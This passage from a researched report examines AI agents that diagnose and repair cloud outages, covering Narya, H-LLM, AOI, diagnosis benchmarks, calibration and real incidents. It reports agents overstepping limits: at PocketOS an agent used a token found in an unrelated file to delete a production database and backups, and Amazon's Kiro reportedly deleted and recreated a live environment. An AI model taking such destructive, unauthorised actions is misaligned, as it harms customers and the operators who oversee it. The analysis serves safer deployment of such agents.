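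The individual experiments show that engineers can badly misjudge what a repair will do. One alert signalled a disk controller error, and 85% of the hosts that reported it failed within a week. Moving the virtual machines off these hosts seemed obviously better than doing nothing, but at first it made no significant difference, because the hosts failed too quickly or their disks were already too damaged. A benefit of about 28% emerged only after months of testing, mostly because Narya had stopped placing new virtual machines on failing hosts. Engineers then tried restarting the operating system, which had worked in a few offline tests. It failed on all 51 hosts where Narya tried it, because they did not meet its preconditions.

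The best action can also change. For one alert about slow disk access, doing nothing looked slightly better until late March 2020, when moving virtual machines became the better choice. Levy and colleagues never found out why, but the bandit algorithm switched actions based on the difference in results.

Narya can choose a repair without diagnosing the failure, because it estimates the average number of interruptions that follow each action for a given alert. This works when the same alert occurs on hundreds of similar computers. A company with one checkout service might have a few outages a year, each with a different cause, and could not collect enough results to compare repairs this way. Even at Azure's scale, Narya waits 10 to 30 days to measure an action's effects. When Levy and colleagues counted the results as soon as the action finished, the average reduction in interruptions fell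 from 8.5% to 7.1%, partly because some of the harm had not yet appeared.

### Self-healing machine learning

The cause matters more when the wrong repair can break what still works. Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, study this for machine-learning models, programs that learn from data to make predictions. A model's predictions can get worse because the data it receives have changed, even though its code runs perfectly. The usual repair is to retrain the model on recent data, whatever the cause. But if a broken sensor has scrambled 80% of the answers in the latest batch of data, retraining would teach the model those answers, and doing nothing would be better.

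Rauba and colleagues propose a loop of monitoring, diagnosis, adaptation and testing. The diagnosis assigns a probability to each possible reason for a decline in a model's performance, and the system uses it to propose several changes to the model. In their example, a model that predicts diabetes has become less accurate. The diagnosis assigns 95% to bad data, 3% to a change in how the patients' features relate to the disease, and 2% to a model too closely fitted to its old data. The system proposes removing impossible values, such as ages above 200, and retraining. It also proposes letting the model use combinations of features. It tries both changes on new data and keeps the one with the smaller error.

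In H-LLM, a language model makes the diagnosis and proposes the changes. It was tested on a simulated diabetes task in which the relationship between the features and the disease changed and 5% of the values in some columns were corrupted. With two corrupted columns, H-LLM restored accuracy to 93%, compared with 71% for the best standard method and 44% for leaving the model alone. With eight corrupted columns, H-LLM reached 68% and the best standard method 54%. The comparison somewhat favours H-LLM, because it could remove corrupted data and the standard methods could not. But this advantage also supports diagnosis, because a system has no reason to clean the data unless it suspects that the data are the problem.

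The testing stage provides much of the protection. H-LLM makes a change only if the change does better than leaving the model alone, so a false alarm usually leads to no change. Because a model is easy to copy, H-LLM can try several repairs on copies without affecting anyone. Doing the same for a live payment system would be harder and more expensive. H-LLM also compares repairs only by how accurate the model is afterwards, not by how long they take or what they cost.

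Rauba and colleagues prove that the best diagnosis, meaning the one that leads to the best repairs on average, has an entropy of zero. Entropy measures how uncertain a diagnosis is. It is highest when all causes are equally likely and zero when one cause has a probability of 100%, even if that cause is the wrong one. The result could mislead a designer of repair agents, because the proof assumes that the system picks one cause at random, according to the probabilities, and then acts as if that cause were certain. An agent that compares expected losses takes every possible cause into account. In the version of the checkout case where a restart can do 100 minutes of damage, such an agent would run a test first because of the 10% chance of a corrupted database, whereas an agent that rounded 60% up to certainty would restart immediately.

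### How language-model agents choose

A language model can propose a repair without weighing the repair's downsides against the chance that the diagnosis is wrong. For example, it may recommend a restart simply because engineers often try one first in the accounts of past incidents it was trained on. Such recommendations can still give good results.

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents for cloud operations. One agent, the Observer, decides at each step whether to look for more evidence, make a change or submit an answer. A second agent can run only read-only commands. A third can change the system, but only with commands on an approved list, and it may run one more check before it acts. The system therefore has to choose between testing and repairing, the same choice that Joshi modeled as a POMDP.

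The Observer makes that choice by its own judgement, which Yang and colleagues improve through training. It produces several possible decisions for the same situation, and they adjust the model towards those that score higher. The score has six parts, and another language model judges every part except format.

| What the score rewards | Weight |
|---|---|
| Sound reasoning that advances the diagnosis | 30% |
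| Targeting the right part of the system | 30% |
| An accurate summary of the previous step | 15% |
| Choosing the right type of action: look, change or submit | 10% |
| Output in a valid format | 10% |
| A suitable level of stated confidence | 5% |

None of the six parts measures how disruptive a repair is. Restarting a service and restoring a database both count as "change", so they get the same score for type of action. The judge might mark down the reasoning behind an unnecessary restore, but the scoring does not require it to. The approved list limits which commands the agent can run but does not help it choose the less disruptive of two permitted ones.

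Confidence has the smallest weight, and the judge scores it according to how far the investigation has progressed. The judge deducts marks for high confidence at the first step. This discourages the agent from jumping to conclusions, but it could teach it to sound unsure at the start and sure at the end, whatever the evidence. To calculate an expected loss, the agent would need a confidence score that matches how often its diagnoses are right.

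H-LLM's confidence scores have a different problem, which is that they can't be used directly to weigh repairs against each other. H-LLM rates each diagnosis from 1 to 10, and in one example it gave 9 to outliers in the data, 8 to incorrect data transformations and 10 to data entry errors. Several of these can be true at once, so the scores are not shares of a single total and would first have to be converted into probabilities. Rauba and colleagues use them to decide which diagnoses deserve the most attention, which is reasonable.

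When a command fails, the AOI agent that makes changes analyses the failure and then writes a corrected command. This is useful if the command contained a mistake, such as a misspelled service name. But if the command ran properly and the fault is still there, it may be better to reconsider the diagnosis. The Observer makes that decision from a compressed version of the latest results and short summaries of earlier steps. If a summary omits a failed restart, the Observer has no other record of it.

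The training data may not help the Observer with this either. Yang and colleagues train it on successful investigations from which another agent has removed the retries and dead ends. The examples show an efficient route to the answer, but few cases of an agent discovering its first idea was wrong and trying another.

Yang and colleagues also report that, in failed attempts, agents often identified the faulty component but applied the wrong repair. The checkout example leaves out this kind of mistake because it gives each cause exactly one repair. In a real system, an agent might correctly blame the database settings and then change the wrong setting. To correct such mistakes, they trained another model to rewrite failed attempts as improved plans, using a successful attempt at a similar fault as a guide. Giving the agents these plans for 37 previously failed attempts raised the average success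 rate by 4.8 percentage points and reduced the variation between runs by 35%.

On AIOpsLab, a benchmark of 86 cloud operations tasks, AOI solved 66.3% without special training, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. This figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. On a live service, the failed attempts would also have consequences. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model as the Observer. Averaged over single attempts at 63 tasks with unfamiliar kinds of fault, its success rate rose from 33.7% before training to 42.9% after. None of these figures measures whether the agent used a more disruptive repair than it needed.

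Bilal and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating such agents that includes cost and calibration, meaning how well stated confidence matches actual accuracy. They also argue that language models should complement older methods of tracing causes, which are easier to interpret and need less computing power. One way to follow this advice would be to have the language model read the evidence and assign probabilities to the causes, and have ordinary software combine these with a table of costs to choose the next step. Engineers could then inspect and correct the table.

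The choice would still depend on the language model's probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities for the checkout service are 60% for the leak, 30% for the release and 10% for the database, but the model reports 95%, 4% and 1%. If a restart can add 100 minutes of damage to a corrupted database, the software would calculate an expected loss of 5.3 minutes for restarting first and 9.1 minutes for running the 5-minute test first, so it would skip the test. The true expected losses are 34 and 27.2 minutes, which favor running the test first. The ordering rule gives the same order of repairs for both sets of probabilities, so the overconfidence only affects whether the agent runs the test.

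## How accurate the agents' diagnoses are

How well a repair agent chooses repairs depends on how often it diagnoses faults correctly. Published accuracy figures range from under 5% to over 80%, partly because testers disagree about what counts as a correct diagnosis and how much help the agent should get.

### Four grades of correct diagnosis

Suppose the afternoon's release broke the checkout service. A diagnosis of the outage could be correct at four levels of detail.

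| Grade | Example of a correct diagnosis | Repair it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Customers' payments are failing | None yet |
| Component | The fault is in the checkout service, not the database | Restarting the service |
| Cause | This afternoon's release broke the checkout service | Choosing a rollback over a restart |
| Detail needed to act | Version 5.2 of the checkout program is faulty, and version 5.1 worked | Carrying out the rollback |

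Google, which requires the exact program and version, tests its agents at the most detailed grade. Most public tests demand less.

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online marketplace. The agent received the half-hour in which the failure occurred, the number of root causes, and a list of every possible component and reason. It then had to search gigabytes of recorded metrics, logs and traces to identify the component at fault, the time the fault began, the reason for it, or some combination of these, depending on the question. It scored a point only if every requested element was right.

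Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed best, solving 11.3% of the cases through an agent that wrote and ran its own analysis code. It solved 16.8% of the questions that asked for one element, 9.1% of those that asked for two, and none of those that asked for all three. Judging from these percentages, 149 questions asked for one element, 143 for two, and only 43 for three. With a harder mix of questions, the same agent would have scored much lower.

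An agent's answer can be counted as correct even when part of its diagnosis is wrong. In one case, the agent had to identify only which component of the bank's system had failed. It named the right server but concluded that the server was losing network packets, when the recorded reason was network latency. Xu and colleagues counted the answer as correct because the question did not require a reason. A repair agent acting on the full diagnosis would have tried to fix packet loss on that server instead of latency.

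AIOpsLab, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues used for AOI, has separate tasks for different stages of the repair loop. Its *Leaderboard* gives these scores for some older agents.

| Agent | Detecting a fault | Locating it | Diagnosing the cause | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpsAgent (GPT-4) | 100% | 60% | 83% | 67% |
| FLASH (GPT-4) | 100% | 46% | 36% | 55% |
| ReAct (GPT-4) | 77% | 54% | 45% | 36% |
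| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 58% | 35% | 30% |

All four agents did best at detecting that something was wrong. Their results on the later tasks were less regular, and FLASH repaired a larger share of faults than it diagnosed. A restart can clear a fault without anyone understanding it, but the repair tasks may also have been easier. Several of the percentages are consistent with a set of only 11 or 13 tasks, where one task changes the score by eight or nine points.

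### Scores of newer models

Scores on OpenRCA tripled in about a year. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) compares three of the company's models, all using the agent software that Xu and colleagues wrote.

| Model | Marketplace | Bank | Telecom | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.2% | 20.3% | 9.8% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.4% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 26.9% |
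| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.6% | 37.3% | 32.7% | 34.9% |

Opus 4.6 gave a fully correct answer in 117 of the 335 cases and scored zero in 136. The other 82 answers were partly right. For example, an agent might name the right component but the wrong cause, which could be enough to restart the component but not to patch it.

Accuracy also varies between systems, which the overall figure doesn't show. The models Xu and colleagues tested did best on the telecom system, which has the least data and the fewest kinds of fault, but Opus 4.6 did worst there. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) audited OpenRCA and two other families of benchmarks, covering 11 systems. They argue that engineers shouldn't treat the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system. A company choosing an agent for its checkout service would learn more from a test on its own past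 outages than from an overall ranking.

Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests how well agents diagnose 59 incidents in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across groups of computers. The agent gets a saved copy of the alerts, logs, metrics and settings, and must list the parts of the system that caused the incident. In one task, customers cannot reach an online shop because a network rule blocks its front end, and the right answer is the name of that rule. In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46% and Qwen3.7 Max with 42%.

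These percentages are average scores, not shares of incidents solved. An agent that misses any of the true causes scores zero for that attempt. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so naming the network rule and one healthy component earns 50%. Opus 4.7's score of 47% therefore means that it found every cause in at least 47% of its attempts and gave a perfect list in at most 47%. Penalising extra names makes sense for a test of repair agents, because an agent might restart or reconfigure any healthy component it lists.

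The original ITBench measures whether agents resolve incidents, which requires a working repair as well as a diagnosis. Shah (2026), in *AI Agents for Incident Management*, a guide published by a company that sells such agents, reports that models resolved 13.8% of ITBench's reliability scenarios without help. Shah doesn't name the models or say when they were tested. Because the 13.8% figure includes repair, the rise from 13.8% to 47% doesn't measure progress in diagnosis.

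On AIOpsLab, the small model that Yang and colleagues trained for AOI succeeded in 42.9% of single attempts at unfamiliar faults. They report 41.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, on the same 63 tasks, a difference of about one task. This suggests that a company could run a small model on its own computers, without sending private logs to an outside provider, and lose little accuracy compared with a leading model of 2025.

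AOI's better-known result of 66.3% allows five attempts per task, which can make the agent look far more reliable than it is. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would solve about 67% of tasks at least once in five tries. The single-attempt score is more relevant to an engineer who gets one diagnosis during an outage.

### Knowledge of the particular system

An agent's score can depend as much on what it knows about the system as on the model it uses. RCAFlow, which turns troubleshooting documents into step-by-step workflows, has some of the highest published scores on OpenRCA, although it uses an older model, DeepSeek-V3. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports its results with and without its knowledge base of rules for handling faults. Its average score across OpenRCA's three systems, weighted by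 number of cases, is 38.8% with the rules and 11.9% without. The rules made about as much difference as the change of model from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.6.

Gopal and Krishnan ran their own experiment on the online marketplace, which has two deployments with the same structure and kinds of fault. They gave GPT-5.2 the same pre-selected evidence every time and changed only the rules for telling one fault from another. An agent wrote the best set of rules by looking at the correct answer for each failure in the first deployment, working out what evidence pointed to it, and turning this into general advice. Gopal and Krishnan then tested each set on the second deployment.

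| Rules given to the agent | Cases fully solved |
|---|---|
| None | 14.1% |
| Rules a model wrote from only the fault types and the names of the metrics | 19.2% |
| Rules people wrote with the help of a coding assistant | 24.4% |
| Rules an agent extracted from past failures | 35.9% |

The extracted rules raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 28. The model's general knowledge of faults helped much less, as the second row shows. To get a similar benefit, a company would need a record of past outages with their true causes, which a new service does not have. The two deployments are also too similar to show whether rules from one company's systems would help at another.

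Telling the agent how to investigate was less useful. Gopal and Krishnan's standard instructions had the agent list every anomaly, group the anomalies by time, analyse each group, prefer the earliest one, and review its choice. When they removed these instructions and only asked for a diagnosis, the agent solved 22 cases without rules, up from 11. When they removed only the preference for the earliest anomaly, it solved 8 more cases than with the full instructions. Neither result is firm, since the first was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons and they offer the second only as a description. But the preference could mislead an agent. If disk use on the checkout server jumped by coincidence five minutes before a faulty release went live, an agent that favoured the earliest anomaly would blame the disk.

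Older statistical methods have not been reliable either. Gopal and Krishnan tested four methods that infer causes from how metrics change together, and all four did worse than a crude rule that picks the components with the largest anomalies. The rule put the right component among its top three candidates 64.3% of the time, but only when someone had specified which type of metric to use. Without that information, its success rate fell to 14.3%, close to chance.

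### Right answers for the wrong reasons

OpenRCA supplies a list of possible answers, so an agent can sometimes succeed by guessing. The telecom cases have only five possible reasons, so an agent that picked one at random would be right 20% of the time on questions that asked only for the reason. Guessing works less well when a question asks for more than the reason. The bank cases have 14 components and 8 reasons, so a random guess at both the component and the reason would be right about once in 112 tries.

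A successor, OpenRCA 2.0, also checks whether the agent traced the path from the cause to the failure. According to *DataTrace* (2026), a paper on similar tests for data systems, OpenRCA 2.0 found that a large share of correct answers had no such grounding in the evidence. *DataTrace* also cites AgentLens, a study of source code repair in which between 0.5% and 23.2% of successful attempts, depending on the model, reached a correct patch through a chaotic or unverified process. Ranking the models by the quality of their process gave a different order from ranking them by how often their patches passed the tests.

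A correct diagnosis is just as useful for repairing a live service if the agent reached it by luck. But a high score that depends on luck is a poor guide to how the agent will do when there are more possible causes or nobody supplies a list of them. When an agent is right by luck, its explanation is also less useful to an on-call engineer, who may see a correct conclusion supported by irrelevant evidence. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) therefore graded the reasoning of six models as well as their answers. They sorted the errors into 16 types and identified some that predict whether the final answer will be right.

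### Artificial faults and wrong labels

Traversal, a company that develops agents for investigating incidents, argues that high scores on the OpenRCA benchmark would not show that an agent is ready for real work. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* describes the benchmark as synthetic and points to cases where the data may not be enough to identify the cause. Traversal has a commercial interest in a different test, and its researchers built one with Columbia University and Cornell Tech that is meant to resemble real on-call work more closely (Gong, Choi and colleagues, *ORCA-Bench*). But Anthropic, which had a good OpenRCA score to report, also acknowledges the benchmark's limits, calling it a "simplified proxy" that does little to test reasoning across long chains of dependent services.

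In a long chain of dependent services, the service that raises the alert may be several steps away from the one at fault. If the checkout service fails because the login service is slow, and the login service is slow because its database is full, an agent has to trace the problem through all three. A model that does well when the fault and the symptom are close together may still fail when they are far apart.

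Artificial faults can also make it unclear which answer is correct. Some ITBench-AA incidents come from a program that deliberately breaks parts of a system. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated for longer tended to blame this program, which counts as a false positive. Such a model has, in a sense, found the real origin of the fault, but the test designers want it to name the broken part. That is reasonable because a real outage would have no such program behind it. But the mistake is weak evidence of how well the model would diagnose a real outage.

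The labels in OpenRCA needed a lot of cleaning because the original data, taken from a series of public competitions, had missing records and incorrect root causes. Xu and colleagues narrowed the data to 412 failures, then had three engineers check whether each recorded cause could be found in the data. This removed 77 failures, or 19%.

Some doubtful cases may remain. Gopal and Krishnan gave an agent the correct answer to each failed case and asked it to find supporting evidence. They classed the failure as a reasoning gap if the agent found evidence and as ambiguous data if it found none. As they point out, this method undercounts ambiguous cases, because someone who already knows the answer can usually find something that fits it. The three engineers could also have undercounted them if they saw the label before they looked at the data.

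Wrong labels cannot account for most of the failures, though. If one in five of the remaining labels were wrong, and Opus 4.6 diagnosed those cases as well as the others but never got credit for them, its true accuracy would be about 44% instead of the measured 35%.

The cleaning also made the benchmark easier than real operations, because the engineers removed faults that leave no trace in the data, and real outages include such faults. An agent in real operations also has to work out for itself when the failure began and how many causes there are. These differences tend to make the scores too high, while wrong labels make them too low, and the benchmark alone is not enough to tell which effect is larger.

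### Evidence from real incidents

Google's A/B test of AI-written hypotheses used real incidents, so it avoids the problem of artificial faults. Mean time to mitigate fell by 10%, which is good evidence that the hypotheses help, but the reduction doesn't show how often they were right.

Suppose an average incident takes 60 minutes and a correct hypothesis saves 20 of them. A 10% reduction is 6 minutes. If engineers lose no time on wrong hypotheses, the hypotheses need to be right only 30% of the time to save 6 minutes on average. If each wrong hypothesis adds 10 minutes, they need to be right 53% of the time. The same measured benefit can therefore come from agents with very different levels of accuracy. The benefit also depends on an engineer discarding the wrong hypotheses, which doesn't happen when an agent acts alone.

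Google reports a larger benefit from its Investigation Dashboards, which gather the evidence relevant to an incident on one screen and run more than a hundred specialised checks written by product teams. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the dashboards cut time to mitigate by about 44% for the incidents they support, but don't describe an A/B test for this figure. The supported incidents may also be the more familiar kinds, for which a team has already written a check. The 44% figure therefore doesn't establish that showing engineers evidence works four times as well as showing them a hypothesis.

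Google gives no error rate for AI Operator, the agent that carries out repairs. Out of thousands of incidents, Papapanagiotou and colleagues show one that the agent diagnosed correctly and one that it got wrong. Google evidently has the data to calculate a rate, since it tests its agents every night on recent incidents and scores the proposed mitigations for precision (the share of proposals that are right) and recall (the share of needed mitigations that the agent proposes).

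In a Meta publication, Shah reports that the company's system for investigating failures in its main web codebase was 42% accurate when an investigation opened. The system first narrows thousands of recent code changes to a few hundred, then has a language model rank them. Picking the right change out of thousands is hard, and a good shortlist gives an engineer much less to read. But an agent that automatically reverted the top suggestion might be wrong more often than right.

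### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

An agent that is right a third of the time could still be safe to use if its stated confidence reliably separated its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones. Its confidence is calibrated if about 90% of the diagnoses it makes with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level. A tester can check this by grouping diagnoses with known answers by stated confidence and counting how many in each group are right.

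Suppose two agents each diagnose 100 outages and get 35 right, so both would get the same score on OpenRCA. The first states 90% confidence in 30 cases, of which 27 are right, and about 10% in the other 70, of which 8 are right. The second states 90% confidence every time. If a company lets each agent act only when it is at least 90% confident, the first agent, which is calibrated, will make 3 repairs based on a wrong diagnosis and leave 70 cases to people. The second, which is overconfident, will make 65 repairs based on a wrong diagnosis and leave no cases to people.

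An agent can even learn from such scoring to hide its doubts. On OpenRCA, a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both earn zero, so the agent loses nothing by guessing. ITBench-AA more subtly discourages an agent from naming a second possible cause. Suppose an incident has one cause, and the agent gives a 60% chance to component A and 30% to component B. If it names only A, its expected score is 60%. If it names both, it has a 90% chance of including the cause, but only half of its list can be right, so its expected score is 45%. Adding B would raise the expected score only if B were more likely than A. The agent therefore always does best by naming only the most likely component, even though an engineer would want to know about B, especially if the repair for A could make a fault in B worse.

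How soon an agent stops investigating is another sign of its confidence. About half of the answers Xu and colleagues examined, right or wrong, came within ten steps, and the models were generally more accurate when they investigated for longer. This suggests that the agents often settled on a cause too early. Gopal and Krishnan noticed the same tendency when they ran the OpenRCA agent, which often left some files unread and chose the first anomaly it found.

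Making an agent investigate for longer does not reliably improve its diagnosis, and a long investigation does not prove that the agent has good grounds for its conclusion. On ITBench-AA, GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns per incident and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns and scored 30%. The longer investigations found more components that looked suspicious but had not caused the incident.

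Google requires its agents to log their confidence, the evidence they used and the hypotheses they considered. Papapanagiotou and colleagues do not report how often diagnoses at each level of confidence are correct. Meta's system, according to Shah, withholds answers when its confidence is low. This makes the answers shown to engineers more accurate only if the withheld answers are wrong more often than the rest.

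Calibration may not carry over from one system to another. RCAFlow's accuracy on the same failures fell by more than two-thirds without its rules. An agent that learned to state 40% confidence on a well-documented system would be badly overconfident if it still stated 40% on a new service.

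## How misdiagnosis leads to harmful repairs

A wrong diagnosis does no damage until someone or something acts on it. Suppose the checkout agent wrongly concludes that the order database is corrupted, restores last night's backup over the live data, and wipes out a day of orders. Besides misdiagnosing the problem, the agent failed to copy the day's orders before restoring the backup, which it should have done even if the database had been corrupted. Whoever set up the agent also gave it more permission than it needed by letting it overwrite live data. Correcting any one of these mistakes would have prevented or reduced the loss.

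People often argue about which mistake caused an accident, so it helps to examine the diagnosis, the choice of repair and the permission separately. The table below lists eight ways a repair can go wrong.

| Kind of mistake | Example at the checkout service |
|---|---|
| Correlation taken for cause | Errors start just after a release, so the agent rolls it back, but an expired security certificate caused them |
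| Several causes treated as one | The release is faulty and the database's disk is full, but the agent looks for only one fault |
| Cheap repairs that hide a worsening fault | The agent restarts the service more and more often while the memory leak grows |
| Wrong target or environment | The agent means to wipe a test database and wipes the live one |
| Disproportionate repair | The agent finds one damaged record and restores the whole database |
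| Healthy system "repaired" | A broken monitor reports errors that no customer sees, and the agent restarts the service |
| Repairs that keep the failure going | All copies of the service restart and reload their data at once, which overloads the database and makes them fail again |
| Repairers acting on stale information | One agent rolls back the release while another, working from older evidence, deploys it again |

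One outage can fit several rows. The best-documented examples involve automation without a language model, because the companies that ran it published detailed accounts of what each program did. Incidents involving language-model agents are less well documented, and the people involved dispute parts of the record.

### Wrong causes and missed causes

If the checkout service starts returning errors five minutes after a release, the agent has good reason to suspect the release. But if the company releases new code once an hour, a failure with some other cause has a one in six chance of starting in the ten minutes after a release. If releases cause half of all failures, and those failures always appear within ten minutes, an agent that always blames a release from the last ten minutes will be wrong one time in seven.

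Companies often install a new version on some servers before others, which allows a better test. If the servers still running the old version return errors too, the release is probably not the cause, unless it has damaged something all the servers share.

Two simultaneous faults can make an agent reject a correct diagnosis. Suppose a new release is faulty and the database's disk is also full. The agent rolls back the release, the errors continue, and the agent concludes that the release was fine. It may then deploy the faulty version again before it checks the disk.

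Repeated restarts can hide a fault that is getting worse. Suppose a memory leak fills the checkout service's memory in 24 hours, and the leak doubles in speed every month. After five months, the service would run out of memory every 45 minutes. An agent that treats each alert as a new incident would record 32 successful restarts a day.

### PocketOS and the deleted volume

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers relied on.

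In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Crane describes an agent doing a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing. The agent met a credential mismatch, meaning that a key or password was not the one the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. The deletion required a token, a string of characters that gives a program access to an account. The agent found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command. Railway's system deleted the volume and its attached backups in nine seconds, without asking for confirmation.

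The credential mismatch was apparently real, but the agent was wrong about where the fault lay, since the production volume had nothing to do with a problem in staging. The repair was a poor choice whatever the diagnosis, because deleting a disk is a drastic response to a rejected key even in a test environment, and the agent could have asked Crane for the correct key.

The token's permissions were also far too broad. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains and did not know that it could delete volumes. He complains that every Railway token had unlimited power. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disagrees. Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace or project, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the difference obvious.

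Volumes deleted through Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the older API that the agent used deleted them immediately. An agent that had learned from the dashboard that volume deletion was reversible would have been wrong about its own command. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that API.

### The agent's "confession"

Crane later asked the agent why it had deleted the volume and published its answer as a written confession, presenting it as the agent "on the record". The agent answered that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had violated every principle it was given.

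The agent's answer is not evidence of why it deleted the database. A language model writes an explanation as it writes anything else, by continuing the preceding text. Here, that text included the deletion and a request to explain it, so an apology listing broken rules was a likely continuation, whatever computation led to the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* also advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot.

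A log of the agent's actions could confirm parts of its answer, such as whether it opened Railway's documentation or looked up the volume before deleting it, but a log of commands cannot confirm that it "guessed". The agent also quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of source code, and admitted breaking it. Read literally, the rule did not cover the deletion, because deleting a Railway volume is not a git command.

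Clearer labels on volumes might have prevented the deletion if the agent believed the volume belonged to staging, but they might have made no difference if it never considered which environment the volume belonged to. The agent's confession supports the first explanation, but an engineer should not rely on it to choose between them. A token with narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion in either case.

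### Whether PocketOS got its data back

Published reports disagree about whether PocketOS recovered all its data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months. But Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back with all its data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was restored "apparently in full".

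Most of the conflict comes from the order of events:

- **Friday 24 April:** The agent deletes the volume. The newest backup that Crane can still use is three months old.
- **Saturday 25 April:** PocketOS runs on the old backup. Rental companies have customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, so Crane helps them reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and e-mails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, he publishes his account. Railway still cannot tell him whether it can recover the data.
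- **Sunday 26 April:** Crane announces that Railway has recovered the data.

The reports of lasting loss match Crane's first account, which described the situation before the recovery. The best evidence that the recovery succeeded is Crane's own confirmation. He had just criticised Railway at length and contacted lawyers, so he had little reason to protect the company.

The reported recovery times also measure different periods. Good Morning America (2026) quotes Crane saying that Railway's chief executive got the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out. The chief executive also said 30 minutes, counting from when he connected with Crane. By then, PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days. The OECD entry's "30-hour outage" seems to be the time that had passed when Crane wrote his post, and his customers were already working from the old backup by then.

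The backups have a similar explanation. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of that volume's backups, and Crane found none that he could use. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made these backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and Railway also kept separate "disaster backups" at another site. Railway therefore still had access to the data, although the customer did not.

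Deleting the volume was not a reversible repair, despite the full recovery. Neither the agent nor Crane could undo it, and the rental companies spent a weekend without their bookings. The recovered copy would also have lacked any reservations they had entered by hand in the meantime, so someone would have had to add them.

A slightly different command could have led to a worse result. In a Railway support thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply was that the cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. An agent might see both commands as ways to clear a database.

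### Kiro and the Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in one region of mainland China lost access to Cost Explorer, which shows them their spending. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

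Deleting and recreating an environment can be a sensible repair. Many engineering teams keep a written description of their servers and settings that software can use to rebuild the whole environment. Autopilot's ReImage did much the same for a single computer. Rebuilding removes many kinds of fault at once, so it can appeal to an agent that has not identified the fault. But the service is unavailable until the rebuild is complete. An agent that considers only whether the final environment will be correct has no reason to prefer changing one setting to rebuilding everything.

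Amazon disputes the Financial Times report and attributes the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It says the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It also says that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the problem. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment.

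The two accounts are compatible, because Amazon explains why the deletion was possible and the Financial Times' sources explain why it happened. A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but might not have chosen to. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. To test that claim, Amazon would have to compare error rates for people and agents doing similar work.

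Amazon has not said what Kiro was trying to fix, so the diagnosis may have been right. If the Financial Times account is accurate, the repair was out of proportion to almost any fault in a tool for viewing bills. Amazon and the Financial Times agree that the permissions were too broad. According to the newspaper, AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers involved did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

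Amazon also says that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before any action. Either someone had changed that setting and Kiro acted without human review, or an engineer reviewed the deletion and approved it. Amazon's public statement does not make clear which happened. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the first.

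The same employee said that AI tools had been involved in at least two outages. The Financial Times linked the second to Amazon Q Developer. Amazon at first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false.

The dispute shows how hard it is to count such incidents. According to Fortune (2026), internal Amazon documents prepared for a meeting about later outages originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents. CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one of those incidents involved AI and that the cause of that one was unrelated to AI. If a company records an agent's mistake as an access problem, its figures will make the agent look safer than it is. A newspaper may also make the opposite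 error by blaming an agent for an outage that would have happened without it.

### Facebook's automated configuration repairs

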